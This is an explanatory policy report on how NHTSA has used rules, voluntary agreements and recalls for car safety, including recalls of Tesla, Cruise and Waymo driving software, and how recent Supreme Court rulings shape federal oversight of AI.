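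On rear cameras, NHTSA had to satisfy both Congress, which wanted a rule, and the White House, which wanted benefits to exceed costs. Congress passed the Kids Transportation Safety Act of 2007 after lobbying by a Long Island parent who had backed over his own son. NHTSA estimated that cameras would save 13 to 15 lives a year at a net cost of $15.9 million to $26.3 million per life, when it normally valued a life at $6.1 million. The agency missed the 2011 deadline, postponed the rule five times, and announced it in March 2014, a day before a court was due to hear a lawsuit over the delay. Waiting had made the rule much easier to issue, because by then cameras were standard or optional on 85 percent of vehicles, up from 5 percent in 2005. They had spread because drivers liked them for parking.

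The same act required NHTSA to reconsider power windows, which can trap a child. The agency had already required recessed switches, and then switches that a child cannot trigger by stepping on them, and it thought those rules had mostly solved the problem. Death certificates and emergency room records showed about six deaths and 1,953 injuries a year, and the injuries that better switches could not prevent were mostly pinched fingers. In 2009 NHTSA proposed requiring automatic reversal on windows that close fully at one touch of the switch. Nearly all such windows already reversed, so the agency estimated that its proposal would have no costs or benefits. Representative Jan Schakowsky told NHTSA that she would have been embarrassed to put that in writing.

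NHTSA withdrew the proposal in 2011. It had no good alternative, because every stronger version would have cost many times more per life saved than the agency's guidelines allowed. The agency had spent years on a problem that was already nearly gone when Congress chose it.

Only one of the eight rules was challenged in court, and the challengers wanted it to be stronger. Congress had ordered a system to warn drivers about underinflated tires. NHTSA favored sensors in each tire, which it estimated would save 124 lives a year. OMB pressed for a cheaper method based on the antilock brakes, which would detect only about half of the cases and save an estimated 79 lives. NHTSA compromised and let carmakers use either method for the first three years. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the cheaper option in 2003. The consumer group Public Citizen then challenged the revised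 rule as still too weak. The D.C. Circuit dismissed the case without considering that argument, because the group could not show that its members faced a definite enough risk of harm.

### Coglianese's objection

*Testimony of Cary Coglianese* (2013), given to a Senate subcommittee, uses rulemaking counts to dispute legal scholars' repeated claim that court defeats frightened NHTSA away from issuing rules. NHTSA lost three cases in a row in 1972, but it issued an average of 56 rules a year from 1973 to 1976, slightly more than in the four years before 1972. New proposals, which a frightened agency might have cut first, dipped only slightly in 1973 and rose above their 1972 level in 1974. They fell sharply after October 1974, when Congress banned the seat-belt interlock.

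Coglianese also calculated that an auto safety rule has about a 2 percent chance of ending in a court decision. He found 23 such decisions between 1967 and 2013. NHTSA won 14 of them outright, or 61 percent, which compares well with other agencies. He argued that even a loss usually did little harm, because the agency could correct the fault and reissue the rule. After the Chrysler ruling of 1972, NHTSA had new specifications for its crash-test dummy in about nine months.

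He also questioned the supposed shift to recalls. The usual totals include recalls that carmakers start on their own, so he counted only those that NHTSA initiated. He left out recalls for violations of safety standards, since those enforce rules rather than replace them. The remaining defect recalls fell immediately after the 1972 defeats. They rose briefly after NHTSA's court victories of 1975 to 1977, then fell again for several years.

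Rules did become less frequent after 1976, and Coglianese thinks other causes explain this better than the courts do. One is a regulatory life cycle, in which a new agency has to cover its whole field at once, so it writes many rules early and fewer later. NHTSA had 46 standards by 1974, covering nearly every part of a car, and had added 19 more by 2003. Public support also weakened. When NHTSA asked people in the 1990s what the federal government could best do to reduce fatal crashes, only 8 percent mentioned safety standards. Finally, the agency's budget for operations and research shrank in real terms from 1972 onward, and the number of rules fell a few years later.

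### The reply

Mashaw and Harfst answered in 2017 that the number of rules is a poor measure of what they required. In its study of lives saved, NHTSA estimated that equipment associated with its standards saved 22,999 people in 2002. One standard, number 208 on belts and airbags, accounted for 73 percent of the lives saved. Six others, on matters such as door locks and steering columns, raised the share to 97.5 percent. All seven dated from the early 1970s or earlier. NHTSA had 43 standards in force for cars and light trucks and could link only ten of them to any lives saved.

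Coglianese uses the same two studies to argue the opposite. Safety standards added an average of $268 to the cost of a car from 1968 to 1978 and $760 from 1991 to 2001, and the number of lives saved each year rose from 1,373 to 14,142. Both readings are accurate. Much of the increase in lives saved came from old standards and state seat-belt laws.

But the year a standard began is a poor guide to when NHTSA did the work. Standard 208 is about as old as the agency, yet NHTSA did not require airbags in all cars until it amended the standard in 1993. Airbags saved nearly 2,500 people in 2002, about a tenth of the total. Mashaw and Harfst's 97.5 percent therefore includes some of the more important work from the years they call an ice age, although carmakers were already adopting airbags by then.

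The lives-saved figures also overstate what the early rules achieved. NHTSA's method credits equipment to a standard once the standard takes effect, even if carmakers were already installing it. All 18 of the technologies that saved lives in passenger cars had appeared before the standards that required them, and 14 were already on at least half of new cars. NHTSA also estimated that nearly three-quarters of the fall in the death rate per mile since the 1960s would have happened without any of this equipment, and a 2015 update found almost the same share. Safer roads, better trauma care and less drunk driving all helped. In the early 1970s the agency did try to force new technology, which it later stopped doing, but most of the lives credited to its early standards were saved by equipment that already existed.

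Mashaw and Harfst are more convincing about the lawsuits. Between 1966 and 1986 courts decided 17 challenges to NHTSA's rulemaking, 12 of them from industry. Over the next thirty years they decided seven, none brought by a major carmaker or carmakers' association. Carmakers had no reason to sue over equipment they were already installing. Coglianese's own list of cases fits this explanation. NHTSA won four of the ten cases decided by 1978 and ten of the 13 decided since. In two of its three later losses, *State Farm* and the tire-pressure case, judges faulted it for doing too little. It lost the third, in 1990, to a trade group for small companies that customize trucks. Mashaw and Harfst overlook that case when they write that NHTSA lost only one rulemaking case after the mid-1980s.

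The 2 percent figure is a weak measure of legal risk. From 1967 to 1976, when carmakers were fighting hardest, NHTSA issued about 490 rule documents and courts decided nine challenges, also about 2 percent. The rate was that low because most of the documents were amendments that nobody would bother to challenge. The risk was much higher for a rule that required something new and expensive.

Coglianese is right that NHTSA never stopped issuing rules, and the timing does not fit a sudden retreat after 1972. The fall in proposals after the interlock ban suggests that Congress was a cause. This weakens the version many legal scholars tell, in which judges drove the agency from rules to recalls, more than it weakens Mashaw and Harfst's own account, which also blamed Congress and the White House. Accounts from the time are mixed. NHTSA officials told Congress in 1974 that they were slow because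 almost every rule would bring a lawsuit. Two years later, a House committee's staff, working with the agency, listed industry resistance, weak public support and political interference among the causes of delay and did not mention the courts.

His rival causes explain how many rules NHTSA issued better than they explain what the rules required. A life cycle can explain why the agency issued fewer new standards, but not why it neglected old ones. By 2000 NHTSA had given up enforcing its passenger tire standard, which it had not updated in more than thirty years even though radial tires had replaced the kind it was written for. It had also left its roof and door-lock standards alone for decades. Smaller budgets would slow every rule, but they do not obviously explain why NHTSA favored rules that carmakers already met. The weak point in Mashaw and Harfst's argument is what carmakers would have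 done without the later rules. They admit that they have no independent data on this, and they infer it from trends, competition, and fear of lawsuits by injured customers.

### The dispute across agencies

NHTSA is legal scholars' favorite example of ossification, the claim that court and White House review have made rules so slow and costly that agencies avoid them. Thomas McGarity cited the agency in a widely read 1992 article on ossification. Studies of the whole government have found much less evidence of the problem. Coglianese reports that Anne Joseph O'Connell studied federal rulemaking from 1983 to 2003 and concluded that the government was not significantly ossified. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee found that between 1983 and 2006 agencies that faced a lot of litigation finished rules somewhat faster than others. In 2012 they examined the volume and speed of rules from 1950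 to 1990 and again disputed the ossification claim. The legal scholar Richard Pierce replied with an article titled *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*.

Mashaw and Harfst object that nobody has defined how many rules a healthy agency should issue, so a count cannot show whether one has fallen short. Two of the studies begin in 1983, almost a decade after NHTSA's proposals declined, so they could not have detected the change. And heavily sued agencies may work faster for reasons unrelated to the lawsuits, such as deadlines from Congress.

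Even so, the evidence makes it hard to believe that rulemaking dried up everywhere. The Code of Federal Regulations, the government's collection of binding rules, doubled in length between 1976 and 2002. Coglianese also cites research by William Jordan showing that the Environmental Protection Agency usually achieved its aims by revising and reissuing rules that courts had sent back. Mashaw and Harfst think the more useful question is which tools decline and which grow within a single agency. At the FDA, for example, rulemaking slowed while approvals continued.

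### What recalls achieve

Carmakers recalled an average of 6.6 million vehicles a year from 1966 to 1985 and about 15.4 million a year from 1986 to 2015, an increase of 132 percent, while registered vehicles rose by about 64 percent. Recalls that followed an NHTSA investigation also more than doubled, from 3.9 million to 8.2 million vehicles a year, so carmakers acting on their own cannot alone explain the growth. Coglianese found that agency-initiated recalls rose along with the number of vehicles on the road, but his data stopped in 2003.

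But much of the growth in recalls came long after the court rulings of the 1970s. Recalls averaged nearly 21 million vehicles a year from 2002 to 2015. In 2014 and 2015 carmakers recalled almost 100 million, during scandals over General Motors ignition switches and Takata airbags that could explode. Larger fines and public anger probably explain this surge better than the earlier legal victories do.

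Nobody knows how many lives recalls save. NHTSA's advisory council said so in 1976, and the agency has still not compared the program's costs and benefits. Mashaw and Harfst estimate that recalls cost more than $4 billion a year. They start from an NHTSA estimate of $100 a vehicle and add indirect costs, such as falls in share prices, which one study suggests are even larger. Their figure assumes that every owner brings the car in, but only about three-quarters do. By comparison, all of NHTSA's major rules together cost about $5.5 billion a year, according to OMB's figures.

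The main reason for doubt is that defects cause few crashes. The carmakers' trade association put the share at under 1 percent in 2014, not counting failures caused by poor maintenance. The Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, has acknowledged that the vast majority of recalls involve no deaths or injuries.

Yong-Kyun Bae and Hugo Benitez-Silva reached a more favorable result in 2011, estimating that a recall reduces accidents involving the affected model by about 10 percent on average. Kevin McDonald, another recall researcher, objected that they had not controlled for several factors that could have caused the drop.

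The 10 percent estimate does look high. In recent years carmakers have recalled the equivalent of nearly a tenth of all registered vehicles each year. If each recall cut the recalled vehicles' accidents by a tenth, a single year's recalls would prevent close to 1 percent of all crashes, about the same share that the trade association blames on defects. But the association counted only crashes that still happen after decades of recalls. It could not count crashes prevented by recalls, or by carmakers building more carefully to avoid them. The small share of crashes is therefore weaker evidence against recalls than Mashaw and Harfst suggest.

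Recalls tend to come late. In 2009, a month after a Lexus accelerated out of control and killed four people near San Diego, Toyota recalled 3.8 million cars. According to *Defective* (Shapiro 2009), owners had reportedly complained more than 2,000 times about sudden acceleration. NHTSA had investigated eight times and obtained only two small recalls, of floor mats and carpet panels. Shapiro acknowledged that the agency might have been unable to find a design defect.

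### What a recall cannot reach

General Motors won the most important limit on recalls in a case about its 1980 X-cars, which included the Chevrolet Citation. The government sued in 1983, alleging that the rear wheels locked too early under braking, which could make the car spin. It wanted a recall of all 1.1 million cars and a $4 million fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). A trial judge ruled for the company in 1987, and the D.C. Circuit upheld his decision the next year.

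The government's evidence was mainly complaints from owners, and NHTSA's own publicity may have prompted some of them. The judges left NHTSA to write a rule if it wanted better brakes across the industry. If the agency had won, it could have required better brakes from one company after another without notice and comment or White House review, under the light burden of proof for recalls. The ruling meant that recalls could replace rules only where a product was worse than its competitors or a part kept failing.

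GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in 1990 that NHTSA had closed one defect investigation after losing a federal appeal, probably this one, and three others because they were similar. General Motors won its case, but a former NHTSA lawyer later said that the publicity had hurt sales of the cars.

In principle, the X-cars ruling should have pushed NHTSA back toward rules. But the agency was issuing few demanding rules by then, so it had no effective answer to some common hazards. One was the danger that pickups and sport utility vehicles (SUVs), which are heavier and ride higher, pose to people in ordinary cars. According to Saylor's *The Road to Transportation Justice*, NHTSA's administrator told the Senate in 2003 that when a pickup and a car collided head-on, people in the car were 6.2 times as likely to die as people in the pickup. A recall could not help, because no part had failed and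 every company's pickups had the same height and weight problem.

NHTSA let carmakers adopt a voluntary standard, instead of writing a rule, to reduce the danger that SUVs and pickups pose to people in the cars they hit. Researchers at an institute funded by insurers found that in 2016 SUVs were still 28 percent more likely than cars to kill people in a car they hit. Pickups were 158 percent more likely, no better than before the standard. For rollovers, which mainly endanger people inside the vehicle, Congress ordered a rule in 2005, and NHTSA required stability control less than two years later. Buyers will pay for equipment that protects their own families, so carmakers install it and NHTSA can then require it, but very few buyers will pay extra to protect people in the other car.

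## Automatic braking and self-driving cars, 2016 to 2026

Automatic emergency braking protects pedestrians and people in other cars as well as the car's own occupants. Cameras or radar detect a vehicle or pedestrian ahead, and the car brakes if the driver does not. NHTSA handled this technology first through a voluntary agreement and then through a rule, so the two tools can be compared on the same hazard. NHTSA has written no performance standard for software that takes over the rest of the driving, and it relies mainly on recalls there.

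### The carmakers' promise

In January 2016 consumer advocates petitioned NHTSA for a rule requiring automatic braking. Two months later NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, announced a voluntary agreement instead. Twenty carmakers, which accounted for more than 99 percent of new cars sold in the United States, promised to make the technology standard on nearly all their lighter vehicles by September 2022 and on heavier pickups and vans by September 2025. NHTSA said a rule would have taken three years longer, and it turned down the petition in January 2017.

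The carmakers had promised little. A system qualified if it cut the car's speed by at least 10 miles an hour in a test at either 12 or 25 miles an hour, or by 5 miles an hour in both. It did not have to prevent the collision or detect pedestrians. All 20 companies had met the target for lighter vehicles by December 2023. The institute found that automatic braking cuts crashes into the vehicle ahead by about half, so even this weak promise covered a useful technology. But the institute's safety awards already gave carmakers a reason to fit the systems, and many would probably have done so without the promise.

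### A rule that asked for more

Congress ordered a rule on automatic braking in its 2021 infrastructure law, and NHTSA issued one in April 2024. From September 2029, new cars would have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 miles an hour, and avoid pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. They would also have to start braking at speeds up to 90 miles an hour for a vehicle and 45 for a pedestrian, even if they could not stop in time. NHTSA estimated that the rule would cost about $23 a car and prevent at least 360 deaths and 24,000 injuries a year.

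Only one of the cars NHTSA had tested, a Toyota Corolla, already met the rule's requirements for avoiding other vehicles. The agency had seldom required so much since its truck brake standard of the 1970s. The carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, told Congress that the rule was practically impossible to meet with available technology. The alliance asked NHTSA to reconsider, won only small changes, and sued in the D.C. Circuit in January 2025. The lawsuit fits Mashaw and Harfst's view that carmakers had stopped challenging rules because the rules required little that was new.

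The lawsuit has not overturned the rule, but NHTSA has begun to back away from it. On November 24, 2026, it proposed to move the deadline for major carmakers from 2029 to September 2031, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said "the technology has not progressed as much as expected." Preliminary tests of 2025 models showed that the systems had trouble avoiding contact at high speeds and in low light. The 2029 deadline remains in effect unless NHTSA finalizes the delay.

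NHTSA also asked for comments on whether the rule is practicable and on the danger of cars braking when nothing is there. That danger is real, and in 2022 the agency opened investigations into Teslas and Hondas after drivers complained of it. A system that must stop a car from 62 miles an hour has to start braking earlier, on weaker evidence. But in the 1972 Chrysler case the judges refused to tie the pace of safety rules to the industry's pace of innovation, and in justifying the delay Morrison comes close to doing so voluntarily. NHTSA estimates that each year of delay would eventually lead to up to 360 more deaths, minus any that carmakers prevent by improving their cars in the meantime. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called it "an unnecessary delay".

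The voluntary agreement put weak braking systems into nearly every new car within eight years, and nobody sued. NHTSA's rule requires far better systems, but more than ten years after advocates petitioned for one, no carmaker has to comply with it yet. NHTSA returned to rulemaking, its more contested tool, only because Congress told it to, and a new administration has slowed the rule more than any judge has.

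### Treating software as a car part

NHTSA's existing standards mostly cover hardware and were written for cars with human drivers. In a September 2016 policy, the agency asked developers of self-driving systems to submit a 15-point safety assessment. It also raised the possibility of premarket approval, which would have required a new law. A year later the first Trump administration cut the assessment to 12 points and told companies they did not have to submit anything.

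A bulletin that NHTSA issued alongside the 2016 policy has mattered more. In it, the agency claimed that its power over defects covers software, including updates, and that a system can be defective if drivers misuse it in predictable ways. The second claim applied the reasoning about overloaded trucks from the *Wheels* case. The bulletin was guidance and required nothing, but it meant that NHTSA could act against driving software under the light burden of proof it had won in the 1970s, without first deciding how well software should drive.

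In June 2021, to help it find faults, NHTSA ordered more than 100 companies to report crashes in which a driver-assistance or self-driving system had been on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. With driver assistance, a person must still watch the road, while a self-driving system does all the driving. NHTSA based the order on its power to demand information in investigations, so it skipped notice and comment. Companies had one day to report the worst crashes, including any that killed someone, sent someone to a hospital, set off an airbag or required a tow truck.

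NHTSA revised the order in August 2021 and April 2023, and loosened it in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report, and they no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash if towing was its only serious result. NHTSA still learns of cases quickly under the order. On January 23, 2026, a self-driving taxi run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, struck a child who ran out from behind a parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo told NHTSA that day and filed the required report on January 28. The child had minor injuries, and the agency opened an investigation.

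The crash reports are a poor measure of safety because NHTSA does not collect data on how many miles each system drives. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counted a record 236 crashes of Teslas using driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. Without mileage data, it is unclear whether the software had become more dangerous or people were using it more.

### The recalls

The companies below filed their recalls with NHTSA, and none went to court over one.

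| Company and system | Filed | Vehicles | Fault | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Full Self-Driving | Early 2022 | 53,822 | Cars could roll through stop signs | Update removed the feature |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving | February 2023 | 362,758 | Cars could break traffic rules at intersections and exceed speed limits | Update |
| Cruise | November 2023 | 950 | After some crashes, a car could pull over when it should have stayed put | Update |
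| Tesla Autopilot | December 2023 | 2,031,220 | Controls might not keep drivers from misusing the system | Update added warnings and checks on attention |
| Waymo | February 2024 | 444 | Cars misjudged the path of a towed vehicle | Update |
| Waymo | June 2024 | 672 | Cars could hit utility poles | Update |
| Waymo | May 2025 | 1,212 | Cars could hit gates and chains | Update |
| Waymo | December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars drove past stopped school buses | Update |
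| Waymo | May 2026 | 3,791 | Cars could drive into floodwater on faster roads | Limits on where and when cars drive, with an update to follow |
| Waymo | July 2026 | 3,871 | Cars entered construction zones on freeways | Update and better maps of planned closures |
| Waymo | November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | Cars stay off freeways until Waymo has an update |
| Waymo | November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars could stop obeying an officer directing traffic | Update |

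Tesla's Autopilot, which keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, is a driver-assistance system. So is Tesla's Full Self-Driving, despite its name. Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, built driverless taxis.

### Tesla: two million cars and a disputed fix

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after Teslas using it had run into parked emergency vehicles. The agency linked at least 13 fatal crashes to foreseeable misuse by drivers. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) says Tesla filed a recall "after discussions with NHTSA". Tesla said it disagreed with the agency's findings, Electrek (2024) reported, but it agreed to add warnings.

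By the end of 2025 the update had reached 2,007,492 cars, nearly 99 percent of the total, according to Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Over-the-air updates largely solve the problem of owners who never bring their cars in, but they also make it easy to declare a recall complete without showing that the repair works.

Four months after Tesla filed the recall, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a fix is good enough. NHTSA had counted 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. In its own preliminary tests with the driver-monitoring camera covered, the sequence of warnings began the same way before and after the update. ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla’s recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot* reported that some of the changes took effect only if the owner opted in, and that a driver could easily reverse them. Tesla had also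 adjusted one of the stricter attention checks after the recall, and the agency wanted to know why. Unlike a physical repair such as a new brake hose, a software fix can be weakened by the company's next update.

The 20 crashes do not prove that the fix failed. In five of them, the driver had unintentionally turned off the automatic steering while the cruise control stayed on, and a warning system might prevent many crashes but not all. But NHTSA had no standard for how closely a car must monitor its driver, so it could only compare the update with the previous version.

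The two Full Self-Driving recalls did not settle whether the system was safe. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation after four crashes in which conditions such as sun glare or fog had reduced visibility. It has since moved to an engineering analysis covering 3,203,754 cars, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, and found signs that Tesla may be under-reporting such crashes. By then the agency was examining nine crashes, and Tesla had already updated the software, but the update might have prevented only three of them, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*. NHTSA was still asking Tesla for information in July 2026 (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

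### Cruise: the state acts first

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's early reports to NHTSA left out the dragging.

California requires a state permit for driverless cars, and its Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's on October 24, 2023. Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide two days later and filed its recall in November, so the software update went to cars that had already stopped carrying passengers. NHTSA's main contribution came in September 2024, when Cruise signed a consent order for failing to report the crash fully, paid $1.5 million and agreed to give the agency more information about its operations. General Motors stopped funding the taxis that December.

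### Waymo: when the fault comes back

In August 2025, Waymo changed how its software predicts what other road users will do. After the change, some cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus drove on while children might be crossing, because the software is designed to keep cars out of the way of buses and treated them as blocking it. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the first case to September 22. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo installed a correction on every car between November 5 and 17.

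According to The Robot Report, the Austin school district counted 19 times that Waymo vehicles illegally passed school buses, including five after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, then emailed Waymo to ask whether it would file a recall for the fix. Waymo's safety board, which had also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses, decided on December 2 to file one. The company had already finished the repair, so the effect of the filing was to put the fault on the public record and give NHTSA a fix it could later question.

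Nearly a year later, in November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 cars because most of the school bus incidents it had identified came after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo answered that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Both statements could be true if later updates helped, and NHTSA has not yet reached a finding.

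The freeway fault returned sooner. On May 18, 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. Waymo took its cars off freeways, changed the software and updated every driverless car by June 29, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Between October 1 and November 9, its cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 more times, as Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Nobody was hurt, but one car briefly drove on the shoulder to try to pass police who were slowing traffic.

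California's motor vehicles department called Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred it from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide and filed the two latest recalls on November 19, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The flood recall that spring had worked similarly. Waymo kept its cars away from faster roads that might flood, starting the day one of them drove into the water, while it worked on a permanent fix, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

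In both the Cruise and Waymo cases, the strongest action came from a regulator whose permission the company needed. Requiring permits gives California much the same advantage that premarket approval gives the FDA, but only on the state's own roads.

### How fast, and how safe

Recalls of driving software are quick when the company wants to make the repair, but they can be slow when it disagrees. Waymo corrected its school-bus software eight weeks after the first known case, sooner than NHTSA could have published even a proposed rule. The Autopilot recall came 28 months after the investigation began, and the visibility investigation had lasted more than 20 months by the time of the July 2026 letter.

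Companies rarely refuse a recall, partly because the repair is cheap. Tesla could add warnings to two million cars remotely. The low cost also gives companies a reason to offer a small change and see whether the agency accepts it. NHTSA can reject an inadequate remedy, but first it has to collect evidence of new crashes or near misses, which put the public at risk.

Each recall also covers only one company's software. When Waymo learned that its cars could misjudge their position around a school bus, no rule made other developers test for the same problem. The X-cars ruling discourages NHTSA from using recalls to raise the performance of a whole industry, and a list of faults cannot show how safe a system is overall. Waymo says its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Rivers. If that is right, Waymo's fleet is much safer than the traffic around it, even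 as its list of recalls grows. A company with worse software and fewer reported faults would look better in NHTSA's records, and only a common test could show which company's software was safer. In December 2020 NHTSA asked the public how it might design a safety framework for driving software, but no standard has followed.

### Cars without pedals

Current federal proposals would mostly make it easier to sell driverless cars. A carmaker can ask NHTSA to exempt a model from standards that assume a driver, but the law generally limits each company to 2,500 exempt vehicles a year. The House voted in 2017 to raise the limit in stages to 100,000, but the Senate never passed the bill. A House draft bill from early 2026 would raise it to 90,000. In January 2025, near the end of the Biden administration, NHTSA proposed a voluntary program in which companies would supply data and independent assessments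 in return for an easier path to exemptions.

The second Trump administration has preferred to change the standards themselves. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the requirement for a brake pedal in cars with higher levels of automation, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. The change makes sense, since a car without a driver doesn't need a pedal. It also shows that the agency still writes rules when industry wants them. Neither the proposal nor a larger exemption limit would specify how well the software has to drive.

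Tesla did not wait for the rule before starting commercial service in Austin on September 3, 2026, with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so Tesla needed no approval once it had certified that the car met every federal safety standard. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles to see how far Tesla's certification relied on its own decision that some standards did not apply (NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026)). If the agency concludes that Tesla was wrong, the usual remedy is a recall.

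## United States, 2021 to 2026: AI oversight after recent court rulings

Congress has passed no safety law for the most capable AI models, so a federal agency that wants to oversee them has to use powers it received for other purposes. Since 2021, Supreme Court rulings have mostly made rules and fines harder for agencies to use, but have placed few new limits on guidance and settlements.

### Old statutes, new products

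For forty years, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a practice known as Chevron deference. The Supreme Court ended this practice in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find an agency's view persuasive and must respect a choice that Congress has clearly left to the agency.

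The ruling hurts an agency most when it applies an old statute to a product that Congress never considered, and every federal agency is in that position with AI. No court has tested NHTSA's claim that its authority over defects covers driving software, because the companies agreed to their recalls. If NHTSA wrote a rule on the same basis, a carmaker could sue at once, as laboratories did when the FDA issued a rule on their tests. A new AI statute could avoid much of this risk by stating which decisions belong to the agency.

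Three days after *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court decided *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), in which a North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018 challenged a 2011 Federal Reserve rule on debit card fees. Most suits against agencies must be filed within six years, which many lower courts had counted from the day the agency issued the rule. The Court held that the six years start when the rule first harms the challenger, so a new company can challenge a rule decades after it took effect.

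Safety agencies are less exposed to *Corner Post* than this suggests, because many of their statutes set a separate deadline that runs from the date of the rule. The deadline is 59 days for a car safety standard and 60 days for a Federal Trade Commission rule on trade practices. Congress could protect AI rules by adding one sentence that sets a similar deadline.

### Fines that a firm may ignore

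In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use its own hearings to fine people for fraud, because the Seventh Amendment gives them a right to a jury. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling might put in doubt more than 200 statutes that let dozens of agencies impose fines.

The Court limited the damage on June 4, 2026, in a case about the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone companies. The agency had fined four carriers about $196 million in total for failing to protect customers' location data. The carriers paid and then sued. The justices upheld the agency's procedure by eight votes to one, but only because its fines are not binding, as the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains. A carrier may decline to pay without owing interest, and the agency may not hold the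 unpaid fine against it in other proceedings. To collect, the Justice Department must sue within five years and prove the whole case again to a jury.

The carriers argued that no company wants to defy its main regulator and wait for a lawsuit that may never come. That pressure remains, and trials are expensive, so many firms will still pay. But the Congressional Research Service expects that more may now refuse, which would leave the Justice Department to decide which fines are worth a trial. An agency that depends on that choice has a stronger reason to settle for less.

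### The president's commissioners

Congress gave members of many federal commissions fixed terms and allowed the president to remove them only for cause. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court overruled a 1935 precedent and held, by six votes to three, that the president may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. The case concerned Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner whom President Trump had dismissed in 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that an agency exercises executive power when it issues binding rules, judges cases or sues on behalf of the United States, and that all executive power belongs to the president. In a separate case the same day, the Court kept the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve.

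The justices decided only the FTC's case, but dozens of commissions have similar clauses that are probably unenforceable too. One of these commissions is the CPSC, which had lost its quorum after Trump dismissed three of its members.

Trump had already ordered independent agencies in February 2025 to send their significant rules to OMB for review, as ordinary agencies had done since 1981. A commissioner who ignores that order now risks dismissal. This weakens one of the few advantages commissions had over agencies such as NHTSA in writing rules. The president's power to dismiss commissioners may also leave a commission less time to finish a rule. The CPSC's table-saw rule survived several changes of president as an unfinished proposal, but it had some protection because commissioners left one at a time. A new president can now replace a whole majority within weeks.

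Congress could still restrain a president by requiring a quorum, or a supermajority that needs votes from both parties. The Congressional Research Service notes that such requirements could also stop an agency from acting quickly, or at all. They would probably hinder rules more than settlements, since commissioners are most likely to split by party on a contested rule.

### The Federal Trade Commission's toolkit

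The FTC has broader power over AI companies than any other federal agency because its authority covers most industries. It generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive act, but it can seek fines, now more than $50,000 a violation, from companies that break one of its rules or an earlier order.

Rules should therefore be valuable to the FTC, but Congress made them unusually hard to write. A 1975 law requires the Commission to show that a bad practice is widespread and to hold hearings at which critics can cross-examine witnesses. In 1978 the Commission proposed to restrict television advertising aimed at children. Broadcasters and food companies objected, *The Washington Post* mocked the agency as a national nanny, and in 1980 Congress stopped the proposal and added more steps to the rulemaking process. The legal scholar Jeffrey Lubbers calculated in 2015 that the FTC had taken nearly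 twice as long to finish rules under this procedure as under ordinary notice and comment.

For decades the FTC sued companies in federal court and asked judges to order refunds. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), which involved a payday lender that a lower court had ordered to pay $1.27 billion. The justices held unanimously that the clause the FTC relied on allowed only injunctions, which are orders to stop. The agency can still get refunds under another section of the law, but it must first win an in-house case or show that the company broke an FTC rule.

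*AMG* made rules more attractive, so court rulings do not always push agencies away from them. The Commission, then under Democratic control, simplified its rulemaking hearings and began work on several rules. It took a little over two years to finish one against impersonating businesses and government agencies. No industry defends impersonation, which suggests that the 1975 procedure slows a rule mainly when somebody wants to use it for delay.

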